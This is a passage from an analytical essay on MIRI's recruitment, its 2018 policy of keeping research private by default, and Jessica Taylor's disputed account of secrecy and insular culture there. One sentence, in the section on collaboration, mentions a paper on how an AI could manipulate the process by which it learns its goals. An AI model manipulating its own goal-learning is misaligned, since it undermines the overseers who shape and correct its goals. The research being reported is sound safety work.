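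She had reminded him of that year's deadline for the US work visa she needed, but she received no reply before it passed. She later learned that MIRI could apply for such visas all year round. Two months later Shlegeris told her that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that MIRI would contact her when it resumed. She asked whom she could talk to about permanent residence and received no answer. Permanent residence mattered to her because she had publicly criticised Russia's war in Ukraine and expected to go to prison if she had to return.

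In 2021 Viktoriya asked about her application on LessWrong. Salamon answered that MIRI was hiring less because of the pandemic and was also reconsidering the direction of some of its research programmes. She knew of three recent hires, all for niche jobs assisting particular people. Salamon offered to talk privately so that she could keep Viktoriya in mind if a job came up in the parts of MIRI she was connected to. A colleague updated the careers page and confirmed that Shlegeris was still responsible for contacting applicants after the pandemic. Viktoriya sent Salamon a message and an email but got no reply. She took a machine-learning job in Germany, and later moved to the United States and joined a training programme for alignment researchers. MIRI never contacted her about the job.

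Viktoriya suspected that MIRI had stopped needing programmers by the end of February 2020 and used the pandemic as an excuse. She pointed out that her theory had correctly predicted that MIRI wouldn't resume hiring programmers or get back to her. But in December 2019 MIRI had publicly planned to add around ten more research staff by the end of 2021. It could have wanted programmers when she applied and changed its mind later, which would also explain why she never heard back. Salamon's remark about abandoned research supports this explanation.

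A former MIRI recruiter gave a less sinister explanation in the comments. MIRI recorded applications in a task-tracking system, but had no targets for answering them and no check for people it had forgotten. Staff found it easy to reject clearly unsuitable candidates but often put off deciding about borderline ones, who could wait a long time or never hear back. The recruiter thought Shlegeris had been better at communicating with candidates than he had. Other commenters observed that large technology companies also leave applicants waiting for months.

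Disorganised recruitment is a barrier even if nobody intends it, and it affects outsiders most. Someone with a friend at MIRI could ask them what had happened to an application, while Viktoriya had to post on a public forum. She also found MIRI's careers page a poor guide to its openings. When MIRI wanted programmers who knew Haskell, people could learn this from Twitter or Reddit but not from the careers page. Later, only readers of LessWrong comments could learn that it wanted executives to run research programmes. This is fairly direct evidence that able people could miss jobs at MIRI because they weren't reading the right discussions. It doesn't show how many did, and the jobs she described were not in agent foundations.

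### Who got the jobs

MIRI's hiring announcements from 2015 to 2019 partly show where its researchers came from. The table covers 13 people named in those announcements and uses other accounts to add what is known about their earlier connections.

| Year announced | Researcher | Earlier connection to MIRI or its circle |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Andrew Critch | Co-founder of CFAR |
| 2015 | Scott Garrabrant, Mihály Bárász | Hired following MIRI's summer workshops |
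| 2017 | Nick Tarleton | Worked with MIRI at the first summer fellows programme |
| 2017 | Jesse Liptrap | None mentioned |
| 2018 | Buck Shlegeris | Spent time among effective altruists and rationalists |
| 2018 | Ben Weinstein-Raun | Attended a workshop run by MIRI and CFAR |
| 2018 | James Payor | None mentioned |
| 2018 | Edward Kmett | None mentioned; known for functional programming |
| 2019 | Evan Hubinger | Former MIRI intern |
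| 2019 | Rafe Kennedy | Did research at the Effective Altruism Hotel |
| 2019 | Jeremy Schlatter, Seraphina Nix | None mentioned |

Eight of the 13 had a known connection. The true number could be higher, because MIRI had little reason to mention friendships or workshops in a short announcement. But a connection doesn't always mean someone began as an insider. Weinstein-Raun had been a software engineer at a self-driving car company, and may have been a stranger to MIRI until he attended a workshop. A fair test would require knowing how people first heard of MIRI, and how many equally good applicants without connections it turned down.

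Kmett is the clearest example of MIRI recruiting from another field. He was a prominent developer in Haskell, a functional programming language. Functional programmers build software out of mathematical functions. MIRI gave him a lot of freedom to pursue his own goal of making programming languages efficient and highly reliable. Kmett said he had attended roughly eight to ten AIRCS workshops, partly to learn which ways of talking about AI safety worked with serious computer scientists and mathematicians. By late 2019 he was helping MIRI recruit through his contacts in functional programming and type theory, a related branch of logic.

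His case shows that a person could join MIRI because of a reputation earned elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about ordinary outsiders, since few have a reputation like his. His contacts gave MIRI access to a second personal network, which helped programmers who knew him or his friends. People in that network were also the kind MIRI already liked. MIRI was doing much of its new work in Haskell, and several of its staff were interested in formal logic.

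MIRI also paid some people to change fields. In 2018 it received $150,000 from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of AI safety, to give skilled people three to six months to retrain. It made two grants that year, totaling $54,000, and one recipient, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, another nonprofit. The grants could help outsiders who couldn't afford to retrain without an income. But MIRI took no formal applications for them. Shlegeris chose the candidates, and anyone interested had to know to email him. The training was in machine learning, so it was little help to someone who wanted to study decision theory.

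The summer programme remained open to applicants. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) invited mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers to apply for a 16-day retreat with MIRI staff that August. AIRCS also accepted some people from other subjects. It invited a friend of Milchior's who had a doctorate in economics and did no computer science, but she was already part of the network as president of France's effective altruism organisation.

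MIRI at first fell well behind its goal of ten hires in two years. By late November 2018, almost a year after setting the goal, it had added two research staff, and Kmett joined a few days later. In its review of the year, MIRI expected to reach six to eight additions by the end of 2019. It had made eight by December 2019, and a ninth, due in February, would bring the research team to 20.

MIRI's hiring probably started slowly mainly because suitable people were hard to find. It had jobs to fill and could pay for them. In 2018 it spent about $3.75 million, almost $1 million more than projected, and put much of the extra into workshops, internships and a larger office. A wider search might have found people sooner, but the workshops had only just begun and took time to lead to jobs. They eventually brought MIRI close to its hiring target.

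The growth mostly served MIRI's new software research, part of which it had abandoned by 2021. MIRI was hiring much more slowly for agent foundations, and still looked for candidates mainly among people it had met. The workshops therefore probably opened MIRI to more outsiders but did little to open agent foundations to them.

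## MIRI's 2018 policy of keeping research private by default

On 22 November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because the release would help with safety in a specific way. It called such research "nondisclosed-by-default". Outsiders who had followed MIRI's papers could no longer see most of what its researchers were doing, so they had fewer ways to find out whether the work suited them or to show that they could do it.

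AI researchers usually post their papers online for free as soon as they finish them. The news site Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* that MIRI was the first to stop publishing all its findings openly, and called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about dangerous research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would produce data on the consequences. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

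### Soares's reasons

Nate Soares, who signed the announcement, thought MIRI was in a hurry because AGI could kill everyone. He expected faster progress if researchers didn't have to write up their ideas or justify them to a wide audience. He also thought the work was partly serial, meaning that some confusions can't be cleared up until others have been. Extra researchers help less with serial work. If a problem has ten steps that each take a year and need the result of the previous step, ten teams can't solve it in one year by taking a step each. But outsiders could still help with the current step, and if they noticed a mistake, they could save MIRI years of building on it.

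In the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong post linking to the announcement, John Maxwell tried to point out a mistake of this kind. He wrote that MIRI used "optimization" sometimes to mean finding the highest or lowest point of a mathematical function, and sometimes to mean an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two had little in common and that MIRI was confusing itself by using one word for both. He may have been wrong, but he could make the criticism only because Soares had published the passage.

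Soares also doubted that half-formed ideas would be of much use to outsiders. He wrote that withholding them would have felt like a much greater loss if the rest of the world had been worried about the same confusions as MIRI. Donald Hobson, another LessWrong reader, objected that this overlooked people who weren't researchers yet. Someone who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its work now, partly to see whether they were capable of it, and would then arrive having thought about the right problems for years. Hobson suggested posting rough notes on topics that MIRI was confident were safe, because dedicated readers would read even those. The objection is a good one because Soares was judging demand by the people who had misunderstood MIRI's papers or found them odd, while the few readers who might enter agent foundations were likely to be the ones who liked them.

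Another of Soares's reasons was the risk of a capabilities externality, in which a published safety idea helps others build more powerful AI sooner. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper limit for a number, such as 1.414 and 1.415 for the square root of 2, and guarantees that the true answer lies between them. This makes calculations more trustworthy than the usual single rounded number, but no faster. If MIRI's ideas were like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, which can. If MIRI's ideas were like probability theory, publishing them might help people build AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind an idea was, so he favoured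 caution and possibly very long delays before publishing.

This argument is weaker if AGI is close, because MIRI's theories would have no time to influence how people build it. Many people at MIRI thought it plausible that AGI was close, but they disagreed about timing, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

The fear of helping AI developers seems to conflict with the claim that MIRI's ideas were of little use to anyone. Soares could reply that an idea with no use today might lead to something powerful in five or ten years, but outsiders could also spend those years turning it into something that made AI safer. MIRI's record up to 2018 included no clear example of an idea becoming dangerous. Anna Salamon, whom Soares quoted in the announcement, recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although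 the work involved no practical engineering. MIRI had taken similar care with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory.

Soares's last main reason was that secrecy would help people think. Many MIRI researchers, himself included, flinched away from ideas when they hadn't had time to consider how those ideas might affect AI capabilities. They reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely at retreats or in rooms where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a long approval process. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues and wait until they wanted to publish it to ask whether it was dangerous. David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain attacks because it might give attackers ideas. He thought it was a real burden to have to keep what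 you think about separate from what you discuss.

The evidence for this benefit is researchers' reports about their own thinking. Closed retreats also differ from an ordinary week at the office in ways that don't require keeping results private. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, wrote that much of the energy of small research retreats presumably comes from their novelty and short duration, though MIRI suspected that there was more to it. That year, many of its researchers lived together in fairly rural places because of the pandemic, and they found surprisingly large benefits in having colleagues nearby and fewer distractions.

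### When sharing an idea does more harm than good

Thomas Kwa, who later worked on a private research project with Soares, has given rough numbers for the danger of sharing research. His team feared that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was useful for building AI as well as for making it safe. Discussing the team's work with other alignment researchers might spread this way of thinking to them, and through them to OpenAI. Sharing was worrying if a team had only a small chance of a big success, perhaps because its members were inexperienced, but its sharing had a 15% chance of speeding up AI whether or not the project succeeded.

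Kwa didn't say how good a success or how bad a leak would be, so this example assumes that a big success is worth 100 points and that speeding up AI loses 20. A strong team with a 20% chance of success can expect to gain 20 points. If it shares its ideas, the 15% risk of speeding up AI lowers that to 17, so the project is still well worth doing. A weak team with a 2% chance of success can expect to gain only 2 points, and the same risk lowers that to minus 1, so it would do better not to start if it had to work openly.

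Privacy also has a drawback, because outsiders might improve the team's chances. Suppose the weak team has a 2% chance of success working privately and a 3% chance with outside help, and that nothing leaks if it works privately. Privacy is then worth 2 percentage points, and sharing is worth 3 points minus the expected harm from sharing.

| Chance that sharing speeds up AI | Expected value of sharing | Expected value of privacy |
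|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8 | 2 |
| 5% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 2 |
| 15% | 0 | 2 |

Sharing is better than privacy only if the risk is below 5%. Kwa said that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance for claims like this one, and in this example those two figures lead to opposite decisions.

In hindsight, he put the chance that the way of thinking was useful at 15%, though he would previously have said 45%. He thought a useful way of thinking had a 50% chance of spreading if the team talked to lots of people without publishing, and a 15% chance if the team was careful. The overall risk is therefore 7.5% for an open team and about 2% for a careful one, and his earlier estimate triples both. With the payoffs above, his earlier estimate makes privacy worth 0.65 points and sharing minus 1.5, which clearly favors privacy. His later estimate makes privacy worth 1.55 and sharing 1.5, which is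 practically a tie.

The assumed payoffs matter just as much. If speeding up AI loses 5 points instead of 20, sharing is slightly better even at a 15% risk. An inexperienced team also probably has the most to gain from advice. If the loss stayed at 20 points but outside help raised the team's chance of success from 2% to 6%, sharing at a 15% risk would be worth 3 points, again more than keeping the work private.

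Kwa stressed that all his numbers were very rough. He concluded that his team hadn't had enough evidence for its fear and should have shared more. Soares replied that he might have ideas that could speed up AI if he put his mind to it, but that this was very different from being confident that any one of them would work.

### The costs that Soares expected

Soares expected the policy to have substantial costs, and he listed five:

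- MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people.
- Researchers elsewhere would lose the help of MIRI's newest ideas.
- MIRI would get less useful feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to judge whether MIRI deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would cause social difficulties and extra administrative work.

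He promised to work hard to offset some of the damage to recruitment. He wasn't very worried about slowing down other researchers, and he expected MIRI to feel the full effect of the remaining drawbacks. These drawbacks were why MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 it was less short of money and no longer saw outreach as something it did better than others.

His remedies for the recruitment problem were mainly the workshops, summer programme and internships that MIRI was already running or expanding. These let MIRI get to know strangers, but they replaced work that anyone could attempt at home with events that required an invitation from MIRI.

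MIRI kept growing under the policy. In its 2019 fundraiser, it reported that donors had helped it double its research team in two years. This growth is some evidence that the policy did not have a large effect on recruitment, but MIRI also had far more money than before and was looking for a wider range of people. About half of the two years had passed before MIRI announced the policy, and most of the growth was in software research. Nobody counted the people the policy was most likely to put off, who were theorists who wanted to see the current work before moving to Berkeley.

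A doctoral student who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout described another problem for outsiders. He planned a dissertation on AI systems that have limited effects on the world and accept correction. He wrote that it would be frustrating to spend his dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew, though he understood the reasons for the policy and thought it might be beneficial. Soares had acknowledged that people might waste time on duplicated work. Duplication puts a doctoral student at greater risk than MIRI, because a dissertation normally has to be original and the student could lose years of work if MIRI published the same idea first.

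Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, thought secrecy by default was "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field of alignment research. He also thought it made a lot of sense for an organisation that cared only about making research progress. Soares would have agreed with much of this. But so many people in agent foundations worked at MIRI that few others could take over if it stopped recruiting and teaching outsiders in public.

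### How donors could judge secret research

One donor, who published a yearly review of AI safety organisations for other donors, found the policy "very awkward to deal with". The reviewer thought some research might need to be secret and didn't want to push MIRI into publishing dangerous ideas for the sake of donations. But an organisation might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something bad. Donors who fund anyone claiming to have important secrets will end up funding some charlatans, but refusing to fund secret research rewards people for revealing things they should have kept quiet.

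The reviewer suggested that major donors could read the private work and vouch for it to smaller ones, but knew of no such arrangement at MIRI, though staff spent a lot of time answering the reviewer's questions. The reviewer also worried that hiding the best work would make the field look unproductive and unattractive to potential researchers. Like donors, people choosing a career have to judge work they can't read, and they usually have more at stake.

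Jessica Taylor has compared the situation to a "market for lemons", an idea from economics about used cars, where "lemons" are the bad ones. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average gets worse. She argued that many people around MIRI justified what they did by saying it helped MIRI, although they had no way to check how useful MIRI's research was.

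The policy doesn't seem to have cost MIRI much money. MIRI had raised about $4.3 million in 2018 by the week of the announcement, and in December 2020 it listed around $6.4 million in support for that year. More than two-thirds of the 2020 total came from Open Philanthropy, and only about $1.1 million came from anyone other than MIRI's two largest funders. MIRI could therefore do well as long as a few large funders trusted it. The total doesn't show whether small donors had lost interest, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter.

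### How much agent foundations research was private

Soares announced the policy in a post about new research that MIRI had begun in 2017, and said the technical details wouldn't appear any time soon. MIRI continued its work on agent foundations alongside this research. In a fundraising post the same week, it listed some recent public results in agent foundations, which it called relatively small, and promised two larger papers. One was by Soares on tiling agents, and the other was by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors on inner alignment, the problem of AI systems that develop goals of their own during training.

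But the policy covered most results found at MIRI, whatever the topic. In 2019 MIRI again said that most of its work wasn't meant for the public, and warned readers not to treat its published write-ups as representative. In 2020 it said that it had many other programmes besides the 2017 research, and that most of their work was also private by default. The public work from those programmes that MIRI found most interesting was in agent foundations, so the policy almost certainly covered some agent foundations research too, though MIRI didn't say how much.

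Even so, people who wanted to study agent foundations had new material to read. Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames was one of two projects that MIRI named as its most interesting public work of 2020. Garrabrant treats the boundary between agent and environment as something we choose when we describe a situation, whereas textbook models start with it fixed. A Cartesian frame consists of the agent's options, the environment's options, and the outcome of every combination. If two people are rowing a boat, for example, we can call the front rower the agent and count the other as part of the environment, or call the pair the agent and count the river as the environment. The theory describes how such frames relate to each other, including when one agent is part of another.

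The other project was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which deals with agents whose hypotheses may all be false. An ordinary Bayesian agent has to assign a single probability to rain tomorrow. If it assigns 50%, it values a ticket paying $100 in case of rain at $50, and prefers the ticket to a certain $40. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a range instead, such as 30% to 70%. It judges the ticket by the worst case in that range, 30%, so it values the ticket at $30 and takes the $40. This suits an agent that is too small to hold an accurate description of the world, because it can act on the parts it knows and guard against being wrong about the rest.

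Some of MIRI's staff also kept working with outsiders under the policy. In 2020 Hubinger began mentoring Adam Shimi and Mark Xu and helped them start research in AI safety. Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate based at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a paper with three DeepMind researchers on how an AI could manipulate the process by which it learns its goals. Neither example is squarely in agent foundations, though, and MIRI might have collaborated more without the secrecy.

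### MIRI's publications before and after 2018

Counting papers by journal date gives a misleading measure of the policy's effect. MIRI's own list of publications has "Cheating Death in Damascus" under 2017 and Andrew Critch's paper on Löb's theorem under 2016, but journals published them in 2020 and 2019 respectively. A count by journal date would therefore place two papers in the years after the policy began, although MIRI had made them public before it.

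Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* lists about 360 papers that 17 safety organisations produced between 2016 and 2020, dated by journal publication where there was one. The organisations' technical papers fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Output also fell at large organisations that hadn't adopted MIRI's policy, including DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the fall, which discouraged them from comparing individual organisations' output over time. A drop in MIRI's papers in 2020 would therefore be weak evidence about the effects of secrecy. They also left blog posts out of these counts because they had collected them too haphazardly, and much of agent foundations appears only there.

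MIRI's 2020 update includes a partial list of about 20 pieces of public writing from that year, two of them by people Hubinger mentored. Roughly eight are on agent foundations, and most of those are forum posts. MIRI was clearly still publishing in the field, but without a similar list for an earlier year, the number can't show whether its output declined.

The donors' reviewer wrote at the end of 2018 that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year, with some exceptions such as "Embedded Agency". MIRI announced its policy only in late November, so the announcement can't have caused most of the drop in publications. MIRI had moved much of its effort to the new research in 2017, and some of that work was already private. The reviewer also knew of a result that MIRI had decided in 2010 not to publish and had apparently never released.

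Taylor, who left MIRI in 2017, also dates the change to before the announcement. She wrote in 2021 that MIRI had produced many fewer good publications since 2017, and that she didn't believe its private research was as good as its earlier public research. She added that disillusionment might have led her to overestimate the change. Another participant in the discussion agreed that MIRI had lost something important around 2017, but disagreed with her on other points.

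MIRI's best-known technical results, logical induction in 2016 and the main paper on functional decision theory in 2017, have dates that fit Taylor's view. Secrecy may have contributed even then, because Taylor also describes limits in 2017 on what colleagues could ask each other. But MIRI was hiring engineers and building software instead of proving theorems, which alone would have reduced the number of papers in agent foundations. Taylor couldn't read the private research done after she left, so her opinion of its quality is largely an inference.

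### What came of the private research

In December 2019 MIRI wrote that its new research was making steady progress, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that MIRI had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling the work back. Soares wrote in the accompanying update that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. The aim had been to find practical new foundations for AI that people could align. These would have replaced gradient descent, which developers use to train nearly all modern AI by making many small adjustments.

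They lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. In 2018 Soares had expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's research significantly. The slow progress is only weak evidence against that forecast, because the project might have gone even more slowly in public. Soares didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Outside critics couldn't have made the subject easier, but they might have found a flaw in the theory before MIRI had spent three years on it.

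The update described the project's aims in general terms but not what its researchers had built or where they had got stuck, which limits what other people can learn from the failure. An outsider who wants to replace gradient descent with something easier to understand can't check whether MIRI already tried the same approach. Researchers often leave failures unpublished, even in open fields, but here outsiders hadn't seen the earlier stages of the work either. The failure changed little for the donors' reviewer, who had never given MIRI much credit for research that nobody outside could read.

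MIRI kept the policy after it abandoned the project. When a reader took the 2020 update to mean that MIRI was moving away from its older research too, someone replying on MIRI's behalf explained that MIRI was cutting back only the directions it had started in 2017 and was still working on agent foundations. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it had focused on engineering-heavy alignment research from 2017 to 2020. It doesn't appear to have published a judgment on whether secrecy helped or harmed that research. Clark had hoped that MIRI's experiment would produce data, but only MIRI could collect most of it.

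The most direct evidence about how the policy affected researchers is second-hand. In the discussion of Kwa's estimates, one participant had heard from a few people that MIRI's confidentiality norms had harmed them, and that some had found the norms "fairly paralyzing". The participant also thought Soares and Yudkowsky were entitled to work closely only with people who accepted such rules, and that others could reasonably be wary of doing so.

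## Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI in 2015 to 2017 and the dispute over it

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to June 2017. In October 2021, she wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that MIRI was already keeping some projects secret from its own researchers more than a year before it announced its policy of keeping research private. She had mostly kept quiet until then because she was afraid. She changed her mind after LessWrong readers responded well to a critical account of Leverage Research, another ambitious organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area, by Zoe Curzi, a former member. Taylor argued that most of what people found bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

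Many replies were about whether that comparison was fair. The insularity claim depends more on her description of life at MIRI and on whether researchers there could disagree with the leadership and stay.

### What she valued

Taylor had a master's degree from Stanford and research job offers from Google and MIRI. She chose MIRI, which paid less, because she thought AI alignment was more important and wanted to work with ambitious people who took the Sequences seriously. Talk of MIRI being a cult didn't trouble her, because she thought an unusual ideology could still be reasonable. She found the research "very fun (at least for a time)", met many of her friends through MIRI and LessWrong, and did some of her best work there, including on logical induction and reflective oracles.

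A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program can consult the same device. A program could ask whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids a contradiction because either answer is allowed when the probability is exactly one half. It can therefore answer yes or no at random with equal chance, which makes the program output 1 half the time. Agents with such an oracle can reason about each other's reasoning without contradiction.

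In 2021 Taylor wrote that she wasn't sad to have chosen MIRI over Google or academia, and had no reason to think that either would have been better for her career or her intellectual well-being. She later added that she had really liked MIRI and CFAR in 2015 and 2016, despite having many criticisms, and that things went bad in 2017. These statements make her more credible, because she isn't condemning everything about MIRI. They also suggest that the culture she complains of didn't put off many people who were thinking of joining before 2017.

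Her one claim about how people got in was that MIRI probably wouldn't have hired her if she had been the type to trust her own judgment over an organisation's, because everything she knew about getting hired pointed towards having little resistance to its narratives. This is her impression, and she gave no example of MIRI rejecting someone for being too independent. While she worked there, Soares wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the ideal MIRI researcher has their own big-picture views about what it takes to design aligned AI. An employer can sincerely want this and still favour people whose views resemble its own, but Taylor's remark isn't enough to show that MIRI did.

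### The rule against asking about projects

Taylor traces the secrecy to a change in when people expected AGI. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in early 2017, another attendee told her that a "short timelines bug" was going around. A prominent researcher was apparently convincing people that human-level AGI would arrive in five to 15 years. She says the leaders of MIRI and CFAR also came to expect AGI sooner, and that MIRI then became very secretive. Many of her colleagues worked on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about.

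According to Taylor, researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to admit having one. They were supposed to talk to Soares instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

A ban on asking colleagues about their projects hides who has a secret one. Without it, researchers with open projects would answer and those with secret projects would refuse, so each refusal would reveal a secret project. But if three researchers out of eight have secret projects, the ban also stops the other five from discussing their work with each other, which rules out ten possible pairs of collaborators. One reader of Taylor's post thought the ban wasn't worth this loss, because knowing which colleagues have secrets doesn't tell anyone how to build an AI. In this reader's view, MIRI could have let people say that they had a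 secret project without saying what it was. Another reader called secrecy between colleagues "nuts", because the people who understand the alignment problem are the ones who most need to think together. A third replied that military and intelligence organisations routinely share information only with staff who need it, because even trustworthy people sometimes reveal things by accident.

Soares remembered the rule's origin differently. He recalled that some researchers wanted to do closed research, and that people spent a lot of time discussing whether a project could keep its direction secret as well as its results, and whether even the list of participants was private. He said he told a group of them something like "come to me if you're having trouble" so that they would get back to their research. Taylor answered that she specifically remembered hearing about the rule at a meeting, as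 an instruction from above, and that she had complained about it and might have got it changed. She accepted that not everyone remembered it, but said that Yudkowsky hadn't disputed in a recent conversation that it was once the policy.

Both of them therefore remember closed projects, worries about revealing even who was involved, and Soares as the person to ask. They disagree about whether the leadership imposed the rule or it came from the researchers' own wish for privacy. This matters for judging the leadership, but either way, a new researcher who asked around the office would have struggled to learn what MIRI was doing.

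### Publishing and criticism

In 2017 Taylor wanted to write a blog post estimating when people would develop advanced AI. She says people discouraged her, arguing that a real conversation about this among rationalists would bring AI sooner and make it more dangerous. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous they were. Her critics at MIRI also worked hard to persuade her that AGI was coming soon and that even talking openly about AI in the abstract endangered the world.

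She doesn't name the person who discouraged the post, and her word is the only evidence for the story. It is plausible, though, because the 2018 policy came from a similar fear that apparently harmless ideas might help AI developers. Someone might worry that a forecast would persuade readers to join the race to build AI, even if it didn't explain how to build it. If MIRI applied this reasoning to blog posts, a junior researcher could have found it hard to publish anything that would build a reputation outside MIRI.

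Taylor also says executives socially discouraged her from revealing things that would harm the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR. She was anxious about writing anything even slightly critical and feared retaliation, although she describes some of her fears as paranoid. Nobody pressed her to sign a nondisclosure agreement when she left, but she says MIRI had pressed people to sign one years earlier, during a legal dispute.

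Two admissions partly support her complaint about controlled information. In 2021 Soares conceded that he had posted "political banalities" on MIRI's blog while Taylor worked there. She had told him in 2017 that a polite statement about OpenAI was misleading, and he had insisted that it wasn't a lie because "excited" could describe how strong a feeling was rather than whether it was positive. *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor's follow-up from December 2021, quotes Anna Salamon as writing that at CFAR she hadn't said things she believed false, but that she "hoarded information to have more control of people". Salamon's admission shows that a member of MIRI's board had used secrecy to manage people close to the organisation, though it was about CFAR and doesn't show that MIRI's leaders did the same.

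Taylor's main argument in the second post is that secrecy at MIRI made the secrecy itself hard to criticize. MIRI asked employees and donors to make sacrifices because of its great potential importance. It withheld the research that would have let them judge that importance, saying the research was dangerous, and also withheld the information they needed to judge the danger. They had to trust the leadership on both questions. A critic inside MIRI was in a weak position because any reply to the criticism could depend on facts the critic wasn't allowed to know.

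Her main example is a conversation with Soares about how close AGI was. She recalled him saying that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already out there, refusing for safety reasons to explain how they fitted together, and encouraging her to work it out herself. She compared this to a machine-learning course whose final project was to design a working AGI without hints. Soares remembered her arguing that AGI wouldn't arrive in their lifetimes. He said he had replied in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing insights were already in the literature and someone only had to assemble them. He denied having claimed to know which insights they were.

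The two versions mean very different things, because "for all anyone knows" can be true even if the chance is 2%, while "probably" means more than 50%. Taylor edited her post to say that Soares hadn't meant to call it likely. She still thought her interpretation had been reasonable, because the exercise would have supported his point only if she could come up with a design that worked.

### Work and friendship in one circle

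Taylor and many others socialized mostly within the community. They spent much of that time "debugging", or trying to find and fix each other's psychological problems, often with techniques that CFAR taught. Some of her most important friendships grew out of this shared interest. She thought she had learned a lot from it and that the techniques were mostly good. There was little separation between work and the rest of life, which she says had benefits as well as drawbacks.

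She also describes a hierarchy in who could debug whom. Someone with a reputation for psychological insight could tell others they were being defensive, but wouldn't accept the same remark from them. In 2016 or 2017 she asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, and he said yes. Salamon later said this was some people's plan, but that people usually accepted others who didn't want to change themselves.

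An arrangement like this makes it harder to disagree at work. In an ordinary job, a researcher who falls out with the managers can complain to friends who don't know them. At MIRI, the friends might also be colleagues, housemates or people who hoped to work there, and they might treat the complaint as a psychological problem to fix. Taylor says she was afraid that people would call her crazy and marginalize her for philosophical ideas that were too weird, though she thought that solving alignment would require weird philosophy. That fear would be particularly harmful in agent foundations, where researchers often try to replace basic assumptions about agents.

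Like Curzi, she grew distant from old friends and family, who didn't understand why she considered her work so important. Nobody forced her to give them up, and people in other demanding jobs have similar experiences. But a newcomer who moved to Berkeley for MIRI would have had few people there outside the group to turn to, and someone with an established life elsewhere might not have wanted to join a group that took up so much of its members' time.

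### "Rarity narratives"

Taylor borrows Curzi's term "rarity narrative" for a story in which a group or its leader is exceptionally important. She says MIRI's version was that it would develop a formal theory of values, decisions and self-improvement, and use this to build a safe AI before the rest of the world built AGI, which leaders thought would probably take less than 20 years. In this story, MIRI's people had a chance because they were "actually trying" and others weren't. Several people also told her that the world would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky.

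She argues that such stories can stop people from learning from sources outside the group, make its social life revolve around a few special members, and pressure everyone to attempt, or pretend to attempt, things beyond their abilities. She felt this pressure herself. She kept noticing reasons other people couldn't solve the alignment problem, until she believed that solving it was uniquely her job.

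A low opinion of outside research could confirm itself. Suppose one outside paper in ten would be useful to MIRI, but its researchers believe that hardly any are. If one of them reads five papers to check and then gives up, there is a 59% chance that none is useful and the researcher becomes more confident in that belief. Outsiders would also notice that nobody at MIRI was reading their work.

As evidence of this, Taylor says that, as far as she knows, nobody at MIRI thought they could learn enough from Kant to read the *Critique of Pure Reason* for their research. This is weak evidence, since most mathematicians and computer scientists haven't read it either. Wolfgang Schwarz's complaint that MIRI's paper on functional decision theory overlooked Fisher and Gauthier is better evidence, because those philosophers had worked on the same problem. But MIRI invited more than 50 people to its 2016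 colloquium while Taylor worked there, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought outsiders had nothing to offer.

A LessWrong user who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade described MIRI's plans very differently. They said MIRI had always wanted to make technical progress itself, but had also wanted better-informed decision-makers and a large public field that could contribute. Both descriptions could be true of different people or years. Someone could also want a large field in principle and still think most of the people in it weren't really trying.

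Taylor doesn't think groups should give up all rarity narratives. The founders of quantum mechanics were a small group with a large effect on history, and she considers her own work rare and important. She objects to groups that claim to be special while being careless or secretive with information, because they are asking for more money and control than they can put to good use. She advises people to test such a claim by following a supposed great thinker's citations, reading the classics, and comparing how much they learn from each source.

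### Replies from people who knew MIRI

Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. He was sorry that her time at MIRI had ended badly, and he praised her research. But he felt that she had misunderstood several conversations, and said that they had had "regular miscommunications" when they talked before she left. He hesitated to say this because people may be afraid to speak publicly if a former employer might respond by criticising them.

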